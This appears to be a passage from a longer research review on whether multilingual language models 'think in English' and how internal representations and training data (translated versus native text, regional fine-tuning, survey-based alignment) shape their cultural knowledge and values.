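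## What the models' internal states show

The wording of an answer shows little about how a model arrived at it. With open-weight models, researchers can examine the hidden states that lead to the answer. Outsiders can't do this with GPT, Gemini or Claude, so most of this research uses models much smaller than the leading ones.

### Four ways to read hidden states

After its last layer, a model multiplies the hidden state by a large table of numbers, with one row for each token in its vocabulary. This gives every possible next token a score. The logit lens does the same thing early, with a hidden state from a middle layer:

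p = softmax(U h)

Here h is the hidden state, U is the table, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result shows which words the hidden state is already close to. But training doesn't prepare middle layers for this use, so the lens can give misleading words or miss most of what a state contains. A variant called the tuned lens first applies a correction to each layer's hidden state. Researchers train this correction to predict the final hidden state from that layer's state.

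A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states. To test whether the states contain information about a text's country of origin, they give the model texts from known countries and fit a weighted sum of the hidden-state values for each country. If the probe then identifies the country of new texts, the states contain that information, but the model may not use it. The probe may also rely on something trivial, such as how a name is spelled.

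Activation patching tests whether a hidden state affects a model's answer. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy a state from the first run into the second, and see whether the answer changes. If a state copied from a prompt about a book makes the model write "book" instead of "lemon", that state contained the concept, though the experiment doesn't show how the model computed it.

Researchers can also compare hidden states by language. They collect the states for many texts in, for example, Turkish, French and English, and find the region each language's states occupy. They then estimate how likely a new state is to belong to each region. A state in the Turkish region resembles those the model computes for Turkish text, but it can still lead to an English word.

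### Whether models "think in English"

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea, already common in the press, that language models think in English. The researchers gave Llama 2 four French words with their Chinese translations, then asked it to translate a fifth French word, such as "fleur". They used the logit lens to measure the probabilities of the Chinese word and its English equivalent at every layer. They could compare the two directly because all 139 Chinese words in the study were single tokens with single-token English equivalents.

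When the largest version of Llama 2 translated from French, German or Russian into Chinese, neither the Chinese word nor the English one had any noticeable probability in the first 40 of its 80 layers. From about layer 41 to layer 70, the English word was more probable, although the task did not involve English. The Chinese word overtook it only in the last ten layers. The model showed a similar pattern when it had to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence.

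Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the training data contained so much English. They did not conclude that the model translates everything into English and back. Most of the hidden state in those layers did not affect the choice of the next token, so the lens couldn't show what it contained.

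An example with invented numbers, based on a sketch in their paper, shows how this could work. Each hidden state has one number for language (negative for English, positive for Chinese), one for the concept of a flower, and one for other information, such as the task.

| | Language | Flower | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token "flower" | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Token "花" | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Hidden state in a middle layer | 0 | 4 | 6 |
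| Hidden state in the last layer | 4 | 4 | 0 |

To get a token's score, we multiply each of its numbers by the matching number in the hidden state and add the results. In the middle layer, "flower" scores 3.2 and "花" scores 2.4, so the lens makes the English word about 2.2 times as probable (e^0.8). The hidden state's language number is zero, so the English word scores higher only because its token has a larger concept number. The largest number in the state, the 6, has no effect on the lens. In the last layer, "flower" scores 0.8 and "花" scores 5.6, and the model outputs the Chinese word.

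In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) drew a stronger conclusion from four newer models that wrote whole sentences. When Llama 3.1 continued a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model wrote the French words. Grammatical words such as "du" did not appear in English first. In Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared in the layers before the model wrote the word for 71 per cent of words in Gemma 2, 69 per cent in Mixtral, 55 per cent in Llama 3.1 and 41 per cent in Aya 23, which was trained on the most languages.

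Schut and colleagues also steered the models toward topics such as animals. Steering vectors made from English sentences worked better than vectors made from sentences in the language the model was writing in. This is stronger evidence than the lens provides, because steering changes what the model writes. They conclude that models make key decisions in a space closest to English. But the English vectors may have worked better simply because the models are better at English. A model that has learned from far more English text about animals may represent the topic more consistently in English, which would make the vector less noisy.

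*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, September 2026) compared several methods on the same hidden states, using up to 12 models and 27 languages. For exam questions in ten non-English languages, the plain logit lens gave English much of the probability in the later layers, while the tuned lens and the comparison by language favoured the language of the question. When the researchers followed two models through training, the lens-based method and the comparison by language seldom agreed on the main language at any stage.

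The strength of the English signal also depended on the model. In translation tasks that did not involve English, it was strong in Llama 2, weaker in Aya 23 and weaker still in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. The early finding therefore partly reflected Llama 2 itself, whose training text was nine-tenths English.

The newer methods have not refuted the logit lens. The tuned lens is trained to predict the final hidden state, so when a model writes in French, the tuned lens may turn an English-like state into a French-like one. Wendler and colleagues avoided it for that reason. Bayazit and colleagues say they cannot determine which method is right, because nobody can independently observe a model's internal language. They studied models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and did not test very low-resource languages, where reliance on English might be greatest.

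The researchers had also expected instruction training to push hidden states toward English, because the example answers are often less multilingual than the pretraining text, but they found little systematic shift. The training could still teach a model American ideas about good advice without changing the language that a probe detects.

### Concepts shared between languages

Patching gives clearer evidence that models share concepts between languages. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) ran the smallest Llama 2 on pairs of translation tasks. In their example, the first task is to translate "book" from German into Italian, and the second is to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the last token's hidden state from the first task into the second, one layer at a time.

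| Layer of the copied state | What the model tended to write in the second task |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

Copying the state at layers 12 to 16 changed the output language but not the concept. This suggests that the model determines the language before the concept. When the researchers instead copied the hidden states of the word to be translated, the model wrote "book" in Chinese.

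They then averaged the hidden states for the same concept across five pairs of languages. If the model has a separate idea of a book for each language, the average should be a useless mixture. If a hidden state is the sum of a concept and a language, averaging leaves the concept intact:

average state = concept + average of the language parts

The model translated better from the averaged state than from a state taken from one language, as did several other models, including Aya 23. The models could also write good definitions of the averaged concepts. These results support the earlier findings, from Claude 3.5 Haiku and from models trained on different language mixtures, that languages share internal features.

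The test words were all simple, though, like "lemon", which means much the same in German and Chinese. Dumas and colleagues did not test culture-specific words such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature. Averaging the Indonesian *malu* and the English "shame" might also give a usable concept, but it could lose the associations with elders and the household that make *malu* different. The researchers suggest that Western biases may spread through the shared concepts, but their experiments don't test this.

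### Gods in ten traditions

*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, published in August 2026, looks for cultural knowledge directly. The researchers took 27 roles from a standard index of folk-tale motifs, such as the sun god or the thief of fire. They recorded who or what fills each role in Greek, Roman, Norse, Finnish, Ukrainian, Indian, Egyptian, Chinese, Japanese and Mesopotamian tradition. They then tested 18 open models in three ways:

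- Probe: the model processed a sentence saying that a named figure embodies a role. A linear probe had to identify the figure's tradition from the hidden states for the name.
- Multiple choice: the question gave the role and the tradition, and the options were the ten figures who fill that role.
- Free answer: the model had to supply the name itself, and be right in at least three of five phrasings.

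Average accuracy was 79 per cent for the probe, 67 per cent for multiple choice and 26 per cent for free answers. In every model, the most common result was that the probe identified the tradition but the model failed to give the name. The study concludes that models mostly have the knowledge but fail to express it, and that training on more text from neglected cultures would not fix the main problem. If so, this would strongly support the explanation that models have local knowledge but don't use it by default.

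#### Recognition and recall

The probe's task is much easier than the model's because the probe is given the name. Recognising "Väinämöinen" as Finnish takes less knowledge than recalling it when asked who stole fire in Finnish mythology. Someone who has never heard of the *Kalevala*, the Finnish national epic, could guess from the spelling. A simple program that used only the names' letter sequences identified the tradition 60 per cent of the time. Probes on the models' input layer, before any processing, scored about 53 per cent. The average probe score was only about 19 points above the program's, and for the smallest Gemma 4 model the difference was not significant.

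The researchers added the multiple-choice test to make the tasks comparable, but it has the same weakness. Only one option comes from the tradition in the question, so a model can pick Ukko because it is the only Finnish name on the list, without knowing that he is a god of thunder. People also recognise many names that they couldn't recall unprompted. Much of the drop from 67 to 26 per cent may come from this ordinary difference between recognition and recall.

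The results for individual models also make the probe look like a poor measure of what a model knows.

| Model | Probe (%) | Multiple choice (%) | Free answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88 | 74 | 25 |
| Phi-4 | 86 | 86 | 31 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 88 | 95 | 35 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 69 | 95 | 43 |
| Average of 18 models | 79 | 67 | 26 |

Gemma 4 31B had the highest free-answer score and a nearly perfect multiple-choice score, but one of the lowest probe scores. Subtracting the free-answer score from the probe score therefore doesn't measure how much knowledge a model has but fails to express in its answers.

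The logit lens comes closer to a test of recall, because the model gets only the question. In most models, the lens ranked the right name first for fewer than a quarter of the figures at every layer. The lens can miss information, but this result gives no evidence that the models usually produced the right name internally and then suppressed it.

#### Problems with the answer key

Some answers in the study's answer key are wrong. The study's text describes one role as the supreme sky god, but its list of entries describes the same role as the thunder god's weapon. The key gives Zeus as the Greek answer and Vajra, the god Indra's thunderbolt, as the Indian answer, so one of them must be wrong whichever description the models were given. The key also lists Yue Lao, an old man who arranges marriages, as the Chinese goddess of love.

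The answer key lists "Prometheus-equivalent" as the Egyptian thief of fire, although Egypt has no such story, according to the study's notes. The researchers left this item out of the multiple-choice test but kept it in the free-answer test, where a model that correctly said there was no Egyptian fire thief would lose the point. Wrong entries matter less in multiple choice, where Vajra is still the only Indian option. They therefore exaggerate the 41-point drop, but probably explain only a small part of it.

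#### What the wrong answers look like

The models' wrong answers look more like guesses than the collapse onto dominant traditions that the study describes. If collapse were the usual problem, a model asked about Finnish gods should keep giving the same Greek or Roman ones. But when a model got all five phrasings of a question wrong, its answers agreed on the first word only 1.1 per cent of the time. The wrong answers tended to be refusals, vague replies or other figures from the right tradition.

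The multiple-choice results for Rome are better evidence of a collapse, since 49 per cent of the errors were the Greek counterpart, compared with about 11 per cent expected by chance. But the Romans took much of their mythology from the Greeks, and the answer key gives the same name in both traditions for the flood and the theft of fire. So answering Zeus instead of Jupiter is weak evidence about how models treat Finnish or Japanese gods. Models did slightly better on the Japanese multiple-choice questions (78 per cent) than on the Greek ones (73 per cent).

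The researchers also copied hidden states from a question about one tradition into a question about another. This changed which name the model preferred mainly when they copied states in the last quarter of the layers, which they take as evidence that the problem arises late. But a hidden state near the end already contains most of the model's answer, so copying it copies that answer, whether or not it is correct. The result therefore can't show that an earlier layer had the correct name.

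#### Asking in two languages

The models' answers are better evidence of unused knowledge. The researchers also asked the questions in a living language connected with each tradition, such as Finnish, Modern Greek, Italian for Rome and Arabic for Egypt. The models did better in English by 24 percentage points on Greek figures and by 18 on Egyptian ones. They did better in Chinese and Finnish than in English on those languages' own traditions, by 7 and 6 points. Those two gains are not much larger than the 4-point difference between two sets of English questions about Mesopotamia.

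However, the models often gave different names in different languages. Counting every name that a model gives reliably in either language raises the average from 26 to 34 per cent. Asking more questions doesn't explain all of this rise. In a check, 12 of the models gave 28 per cent of the names when asked with five phrasings in each language, compared with 23 per cent when asked with ten phrasings in English. If a model reliably gives a name in Finnish, it has that name stored, even if it never gives it in English. This is good evidence of unused knowledge, but it accounts for only about 8 points, far less than the 53-point gap between the probe and the free answers.

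Steering, which means changing a model's hidden states, gives similar evidence. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that steering brought out significantly rarer cultural concepts than prompting did, although the benefit varied between cultures.

Mythology may also be a favourable case, because many English books cover Norse and Egyptian gods but few describe what people in Assam eat for breakfast. The study leaves out sub-Saharan African, Native American, Polynesian and Australian traditions, partly because the researchers wanted a published source for every entry.

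### Overlap between neighbouring cultures

Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Entangled in Representations*, studied a different problem, that of models mixing up their knowledge of different cultures. They asked three small models everyday questions, mostly from BLEnD, about 14 countries and regions. They combined the hidden states for the nouns and verbs in each answer and patched the result into a second prompt that asked for a list of cultural knowledge. In their example, a model names Zakynthos as a popular holiday destination for Greeks. The lists drawn from its hidden states include Crete, Rhodes and Mount Olympus, but also Istanbul, which is in Turkey.

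The researchers then measured how much the lists for different cultures overlapped. They gave extra weight to items that came up unusually often for a culture:

distinctiveness = (count − expected count)² / expected count

Items that came up less often than expected got no weight. The overlap from China to South Korea is the sum of the Chinese distinctiveness scores of all items that are also distinctive for South Korea. Suppose an item comes up 9 times for China and 5 times for South Korea, and the expected count is 4 for each. The item adds 25 / 4 = 6.25 to the overlap from China to South Korea, but only 1 / 4 = 0.25 to the overlap in the other direction. A large overlap from China to South Korea means that much of what is most typical of China in the model also comes up for South Korea.

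Llama 3.1 had large overlaps of this kind from China to South Korea and from Iran to Azerbaijan. This resembles the errors on knowledge tests, where GPT-4 often answered questions about Azerbaijan with facts about its neighbours. But the score doesn't distinguish mistakes from things the two countries share. Iranians and Azerbaijanis both celebrate Nowruz, the spring new year, and a model that lists it for both is right. The score also gives little weight to items that come up everywhere, so it would mostly miss a tendency to default to American answers.

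In a multiple-choice test, the models chose wrong answers from well-resourced cultures or from the same region only 1 to 4 percentage points more often than other wrong answers.

Assam, Azerbaijan and Ethiopia had only narrow connections to other cultures, though one might expect the least documented cultures to overlap most with bigger ones. Yu and colleagues think this is because the models have too little distinctive knowledge of these places for much of it to overlap, rather than a sign of fairness. The models were also less accurate on questions about poorly documented cultures. For these cultures, the researchers recommend adding knowledge, whereas the mythology study recommends improving how models express the knowledge they already have. Each recommendation could be right for the material its study examined.

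Yu and colleagues also found that the models had some knowledge they were not using. When they put the lists into the prompt, Llama's accuracy on BLEnD questions rose from 48 to 55 per cent, and the other two models gained 2 to 4 points. Adding a sentence that named the culture did not help Llama. Since the lists came from Llama's own hidden states, it must already have had some of the information it needed.

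### Culture neurons

Two research groups have looked for the parts of a model that deal with culture. They studied neurons, the individual units in a layer that are active for some inputs and inactive for others. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, recorded how often each neuron was active on texts from English-speaking, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian culture. They measured how evenly its activity was spread:

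H = −Σ p log p

Here p is each culture's share of the neuron's activity. Suppose a neuron is active for 60 per cent of the Persian tokens and 4 per cent of the tokens from each of the other five cultures. Its shares are 0.75 for Persian and 0.05 for each of the others, which gives H = 0.96. A neuron that is equally active for all six has H = 1.79. The researchers selected the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest H. They identified language neurons in the same way, using Wikipedia, and removed them from the list. On average, 56.7 per cent of the culture neurons remained.

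This method doesn't fully separate culture from language, because the two sets of texts differ in style. The culture texts included idioms, fairy tales, polite requests and survey statements, while the language texts were encyclopedia articles. A neuron that responds to informal German but not to encyclopedia German could therefore count as a neuron for German culture. The method also selects 1 per cent of neurons whatever they do, so it will always find some. The experiments that switch these neurons off are stronger evidence, and Namazifard and Galke report that they could change culture neurons independently of language neurons.

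Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, instead looked for neurons that drive a model's behaviour on cultural tasks. Some supported tasks about every culture and others mainly tasks about one, and together they made up less than 1 per cent of all neurons. Switching them off lowered scores on cultural tests by up to 30 per cent but hardly changed scores on general language tests. Switching off the neurons for one culture also lowered scores for related cultures, which fits the overlaps that Yu and colleagues found.

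Yamamoto and colleagues found these neurons mostly in the early and middle layers, while Namazifard and Galke found theirs mostly in the upper layers. The two teams may have found different kinds of neurons, since a neuron can respond to Persian text without helping the model answer questions about Iran.

The results from switching neurons off are good evidence that models store some cultural knowledge separately from their general language skills. This counts against the idea that a multilingual model merely puts the same content into different languages. But the results don't show whose view of a culture that knowledge reflects. A neuron that helps with questions about Iran may encode information from English travel guides.

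### English-like states and English-speaking values

The evidence doesn't establish that English-like hidden states give a model an American worldview, so we can't assume that they explain the advice Barkin's friend received in Indonesia.

Suppose the logit lens showed "shame" in the middle layers while a model processed the word *malu*. English has no exact equivalent, so any English token the lens showed would be an approximation. The hidden state might still represent the word's connection to elders and the household in numbers that don't affect the lens's output, like the 6 in the flower example. The models Barkin questioned could explain the social side of *malu* when he asked for a definition, so they had that knowledge regardless of which language a probe might have found in their internal states.

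The reverse is also possible. If a model learned its advice about personal boundaries from self-help articles translated into Indonesian, its hidden states could look Indonesian by every method while its advice still reflected American assumptions.

English text doesn't contain a single set of values. It includes Nigerian newspapers and Indian novels. GPT-4o's survey answers in English were closest to those of people in Finland. Veselovsky and colleagues got mostly local answers when they asked questions in English that named Turkey or Russia, so working in English evidently doesn't prevent local answers.

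An English bias in shared concepts could still affect the advice a model gives. If a model's concept of success is closest to what English-speaking writers associate with the word, the model might start from those associations in every language. But Wendler and colleagues left the effects on behaviour to later research, and Schut and colleagues steered the topic of a sentence, not the values in it. To test the connection, researchers would have to make the hidden states less English-like and then check whether the advice moved closer to what local people say.

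Some researchers now look for values inside models without going through language. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) made steering vectors from contrasting ways of behaving in a situation. The vectors shifted some models' values without retraining, but other models were harder to shift. Changing one value also tended to change others, in ways that resembled the links between values in human surveys. A developer who steered a model to give more weight to family, for instance, might also change its answers about religion.

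## Experiments that change the training

Hidden states can suggest that a model lacks a fact, or has it but fails to use it, but they can't show which training text would have helped. Researchers study that by training similar models on different text and comparing the results. Training is expensive, so most of these experiments use models much smaller than the commercial ones, and few change only one thing at a time.

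### Native and translated text in equal amounts

Idahl and colleagues trained several models of about 2 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens and with the same design and settings. They trained one group on ordinary web pages in several languages and the other on English pages machine-translated into those languages. The models trained on translated text scored higher on standard tests in Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish. After 28 billion tokens, a model trained on translated text matched the final score of the model trained on ordinary pages, and by the end it scored about 15 per cent higher.

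The English pages were the ones a quality filter had rated highest. Idahl and colleagues accept that this selection could explain the whole lead, so the result doesn't show that translation improves text. Many of the tests were also translated from English.

Throughout training, both native-text models scored higher than both translated-text models on the Norwegian idioms and quiz questions. Later in training, the translated-text models scored higher on Norwegian versions of two English tests of common sense and school science. The translated text came from better-filtered pages, which makes those models' lower scores on idioms and the quiz stronger evidence for the value of native text. But the researchers trained each model only once, and the quiz mixes Norwegian topics with general knowledge. English pages also cover Norway fairly well, so the gap could be wider for a less-covered country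 such as Malta, which they didn't test.

A smaller study, *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, repeated the comparison for Indonesian and Tamil. After pretraining, all its models learned three tasks from translated English examples: telling positive reviews from negative ones, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting Indonesian comments into hateful, rough and clean. The table shows the accuracy of the largest models, which had 774 million parameters.

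| Pretraining text | Sentiment, Indonesian (%) | Inference, Indonesian (%) | Toxicity, Indonesian (%) | Sentiment, Tamil (%) | Inference, Tamil (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0 | 37.1 | 41.0 | 75.8 | 40.0 |
| Native | 63.7 | 56.6 | 54.7 | 86.2 | 43.4 |
| Translated | 62.6 | 61.6 | 45.2 | 90.6 | 43.6 |
| Translated, then some native | 63.7 | 61.4 | 48.3 | 92.1 | 45.6 |

Translated text was about as good as native text, or better, for everything except toxicity. On toxicity, translated text raised the score of a model with no pretraining by only 4 points, while native text raised it by 14. This fits the Norwegian results, since whether a comment is an insult depends on local usage. However, the gap may partly reflect the amount of data, because the native Indonesian model had 4.3 billion tokens to learn from and the translated one only 2.9 billion. It may also have more to do with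 slang than with norms, since half of the English source text came from educational web pages.

The Tamil results show that a sentiment test reveals little about the training text. The translation software scored 38.7 out of 100 for Indonesian on a measure of overlap with human translations, but only 4.6 for Tamil. The model trained on this poor Tamil still did better on the sentiment test than the model trained on native Tamil text.

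The result in the last row is the most useful for languages with little text. Adding 1 billion native tokens after the translated ones recovered about a third of the lost accuracy on toxicity, using less than a quarter as much native Indonesian text as the native-only model.

### Further training in one language

To build a model for a smaller language, developers usually train an existing general model further on text in that language. AI Singapore has built several versions of SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asia, this way. The clearest test of what such training adds comes from the Basque Country, where *BertaQA* compared Meta's Llama 2 with versions trained further on Basque news and other web pages. The models answered multiple-choice questions in English, each with three options.

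| Llama 2 version | Basque topics, before → after (%) | World topics, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 41.5 → 47.7 | 64.3 → 53.3 |
| 13 billion | 43.6 → 56.6 | 70.4 → 67.5 |
| 70 billion | 49.2 → 62.6 | 77.7 → 73.6 |

The questions were in English, so better Basque can't explain the gains. The models seem to have learned facts from Basque pages, such as the birthplace of a Basque pelota champion, and then used them in English. This is some of the best evidence that the original model lacked local knowledge. The gain is also larger after correcting for guessing. If a model either knows an answer or picks one of the three options at random, the largest version went from knowing 24 per cent of the answers on Basque topics to knowing 44 per cent.

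The models also lost some general knowledge during this training, and the smallest one lost more on world topics than it gained on Basque ones. GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger general model of the time, scored 72.2 per cent on the Basque topics in English. Regional text didn't make up for the difference between the models, as with the small French model that knew less about France than larger general ones.

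Regional training does not always add knowledge. In two of the five adapted models that Zhang and colleagues tested, it seemed mainly to improve proficiency.

### Open multilingual models

Some developers include many languages from the start. Two Swiss technical universities and the national supercomputing centre built Apertus and published both the model and its training text. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. About 40 per cent of the text was not in English, and the developers left out pages whose owners had opted out of AI training. The multilingual text came from FineWeb2, which has little besides the Bible and Wikipedia for many smaller languages, so the model could have learned the local knowledge of fewer communities than the number of languages suggests.

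The table compares the smaller Apertus with OLMo 2, an American model of similar size that its developers did not design for multilingual use. The scores are from before post-training.

| Test | Language of the questions | Apertus 8B (%) | OLMo 2 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | English | 61.6 | 60.5 |
| Global MMLU | Many | 55.3 | 41.1 |
| INCLUDE, first version | 44 languages | 54.8 | 33.8 |
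| BLEnD, multiple choice | English | 72.2 | 73.2 |

Apertus scored far higher than OLMo 2 when the questions were in many languages, but it had no advantage on BLEnD's English questions. This suggests that the additional languages improved its language proficiency more than the local knowledge it can use in English. However, Apertus may have more local knowledge that it uses only in the local language, and the two models differ in many ways besides their training languages. OLMo 2 was 14 points ahead on CulturalBench, but that test may partly measure how models handle its format, since a model with only 1.7 billion parameters also beat Llama 3.1 70B on it.

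The developers also wrote a test of Swiss regional knowledge in English, German, French, Italian and Romansh. The larger of the Swiss-built Apertus models scored 60.2 per cent, slightly below the smaller one and well below Qwen2.5 72B, a Chinese model that scored 72.7.

Tiny Aya, from the Canadian company Cohere, is a much smaller model, with 3.35 billion parameters and support for 70 languages. In *Tiny Aya*, Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues (2026) first trained one general version, then trained copies of it on different mixtures of example answers for different regions. They merged each regional copy with a version trained on all regions to preserve its general skills. One of the resulting models specialises in South Asia, another in Africa and West Asia, and the third in Europe and the Asia-Pacific.

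English was the most common language in every training mixture, including the regional ones, and it was especially dominant in the South Asian mixture, which had only nine other languages. The regional versions improved translation quality by up to 5.5 points in South Asia and by 1.7 on average in Africa. This is a useful gain in proficiency, but a model that translates Telugu better doesn't necessarily know more about Telangana.

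The general version may also be less balanced than its developers intended. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026), an outside test of language skills, found a strong skew toward the best-resourced languages.

### Who writes the instructions and ratings

If English-speaking norms enter a model mainly during post-training, it should matter whether local speakers wrote the example questions and answers. Salamanca and colleagues acknowledge that translated prompts "inherit English-centric framing and neglect cultural dimensions". They still used translation because many of their languages had few examples, and then tried to repair the translations.

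Two other language models repaired some of Tiny Aya's translated prompts by rewriting them to sound more natural and include local references. Three models then answered each prompt, and one of them combined the best parts of the answers. This probably helps with clumsy wording. But if all three models treat a family quarrel as a matter of personal boundaries, the combined answer will too, even if the prompt has local names and dishes, and Tiny Aya will learn it as an example of good advice.

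To include local values in the ratings, the Apertus developers wrote a Swiss AI Charter with 11 principles and used it to train the model's answers on controversial topics. In a survey, between 93 and 99 per cent of those who gave an opinion agreed with each principle. But the principles include preventing harm and communicating respectfully, which people in most countries would probably support too, so the charter may not capture what is distinctive about Swiss values. A Chinese model, Qwen3, then rated how well each answer followed the charter, so Qwen3's interpretation of words such as "respectful" determined which answers Apertus learned to prefer.

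None of these projects compared local writers with translation directly. A good experiment would start with three copies of one model. The first would be trained on translated questions and answers, the second on the same translated questions with answers by local writers, and the third on questions and answers that local people wrote. Local readers would judge the advice without knowing which copy produced it. Comparing the first two copies would show the effect of having local people write the answers, and comparing the last two would show the effect of having them write the questions too. Ratings need a similar test. Local and foreign raters would choose between the same pairs of answers, and each group's choices would be used to train a separate copy.

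The closest evidence is indirect. Guo and colleagues made two models' Chinese sentence structure more natural by training them to prefer answers by Chinese writers, but they didn't test the content of the models' advice. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* recommends translating examples for tasks like sentiment and saving local annotators for tasks like toxicity. The recommendation is sensible, but all the models in that study learned from translated examples, so the study doesn't show how much local annotation would help.

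### Training a model on its own most consistent answers

Another approach needs no local writers at all. Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Consensus*, assume that a model already has much local knowledge but can reach it more easily in one language than in another. Their method, published in May, uses the model's steadier language to teach the other one:

1. The model writes questions based on English statements about different cultures, and Google Translate puts each question into the local language.
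2. The model answers each question several times in English and several times in the local language.
3. A second program measures how similar in meaning the answers within each language are. The language with the higher average similarity counts as the stronger one for that question.
4. The answer most similar to the others in the stronger language becomes the reference answer, and Google Translate puts it into the weaker language.
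5. The model writes a critique of one of its own weaker-language answers by comparing it with the reference.
6. The model then trains on the question, its first answer, the critique and the reference.

Suppose the model answers a question about Korea three times in Korean and three times in English. The three pairs of Korean answers have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which average 0.8. The English pairs average 0.5, so Korean is the stronger language. The Korean answer with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to the other two has the highest average, 0.85, so its English translation becomes the reference.

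Soegeng and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on BLEnD's short-answer questions. They report an average gain of 5.03 per cent on the English questions, but the average in their results table rises by 5.4 points, from 53.6 to 58.9. The table below gives the scores for five places.

| Place | English, before → after | Local language, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 52.7 → 61.6 | 62.9 → 72.3 |
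| South Korea | 52.0 → 59.4 | 53.7 → 52.2 |
| China | 62.7 → 66.5 | 60.1 → 55.7 |
| Northern Nigeria | 35.4 → 38.9 | 24.6 → 21.3 |
| Ethiopia | 40.7 → 44.7 | 4.2 → 1.7 |

The English scores rose for all 16 places. Since the reference answers came from the model itself, this supports the idea that it had knowledge it wasn't using. But some of the improvement has another source. Scores also rose by 2 to 3 points for Britain and the United States, although the training questions about culture excluded places where the local language is English. When the researchers picked reference answers at random instead of by consistency, the English average still rose by 2.3 points. Choosing consistent answers therefore accounts for about 3 points of the 5.4-point gain, and learning from critiques or from the expected form of an answer may account for the rest.

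Outside Britain and the United States, the average score in the local language barely changed, going from 40.7 to 40.5. The model got better at answering questions about northern Nigeria in English but slightly worse at answering them in Hausa. Scores also fell in Assamese and Sundanese. The researchers attribute the losses in all three languages to a lack of training examples, since these languages made up less than 1 per cent of the cultural data.

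Consistent answers can also be wrong. GPT-4 answered "seblak" to every question about food in West Java. If a model did this in English but gave several different, correct answers in Sundanese, the method would count English as the stronger language because its answers were more consistent, and training would teach the model to say "seblak" in Sundanese too. The method is especially likely to go wrong on questions with many good answers. Local people often gave different answers to BLEnD's questions, so some variety in a model's answers is a sign of knowledge.

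Requiring the answers in the two languages to agree would catch some of these errors, but not the ones they share. Agreement adds evidence only if the answers have independent sources. Here both come from one model, which may have been trained on an English travel article and its Indonesian translation. A mistake in the article would then appear in both languages, and the agreement would make it look confirmed. Only an outside check, such as a local reader or a reliable local source, can catch that mistake.

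### When training on survey answers removes differences

Developers can also train a model directly on what people in different countries say they believe. *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, September 2026) tested what this does to six open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, using answers to the World Values Survey from 14 countries, including Nigeria, China, Jordan, Bolivia and the United States. Each prompt, in English, told the model to answer as a person of a given country, region, age, sex, education, social class and marital status. The researchers trained the models on the answers of 20 people per country and tested them on 80 other people per country with 31 questions.

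They measured how similar two answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. For questions with ordered options, the formula is

similarity = 1 − |a − b| / (n − 1)

where a and b are the positions of the two answers and n is the number of options. On a four-point scale, answers 1 and 3 have a similarity of 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. For questions without an order, the similarity is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't.

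Alignment is the average similarity between the model's answer when imitating a person and that person's real answer. Diversity is the average difference, calculated as 1 minus similarity, between the model's answers when imitating people from different countries. Both scores are multiplied by 100. A perfect imitation would score 100 on alignment and 37.9 on diversity, the same diversity as the real respondents.

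Training raised alignment for every model, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points, and reduced diversity much more.

| Model | Diversity, before → after | Different options used per question, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 → 5.7 | 2.48 → 1.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 → 10.0 | 2.06 → 1.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 → 3.9 | 2.31 → 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 → 5.1 | 2.66 → 1.06 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 → 10.0 | 2.39 → 1.42 |
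| Mistral 7B | 26.9 → 5.7 | 2.64 → 1.19 |
| Real respondents | 37.9 | 3.61 |

After training, Gemma and Qwen2.5 gave nearly everyone the same answer to a typical question, whether the prompt described a Nigerian or a New Zealander. Leaving American and Australian answers out of the training data didn't prevent this, and Gemma's diversity fell to 0.5 without them. The models lost differences between countries in general, which is a separate problem from defaulting to American values.

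A model that gives less varied answers can score better on alignment. Suppose 60 per cent of people choose A and 40 per cent choose B, and the model can't tell who would choose which. If it gives the two answers in the right proportions, it will match people 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent of the time. If it always answers A, it will match them 60 per cent of the time, but its diversity will be zero. The trained models did move toward majorities, choosing the most common human answer 48 to 58 per cent of the time, up from 39 to 42 per cent.

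The researchers always took the model's most probable answer, which may exaggerate the loss. A model that had learned the 60–40 split perfectly would still have answered A every time. The target of 37.9 is also too high for such a test, because it includes differences between individuals that nobody could predict from a short description. The diversity of each country's most common answers would be a fairer target. But these objections don't explain why the models treated such different countries almost alike.

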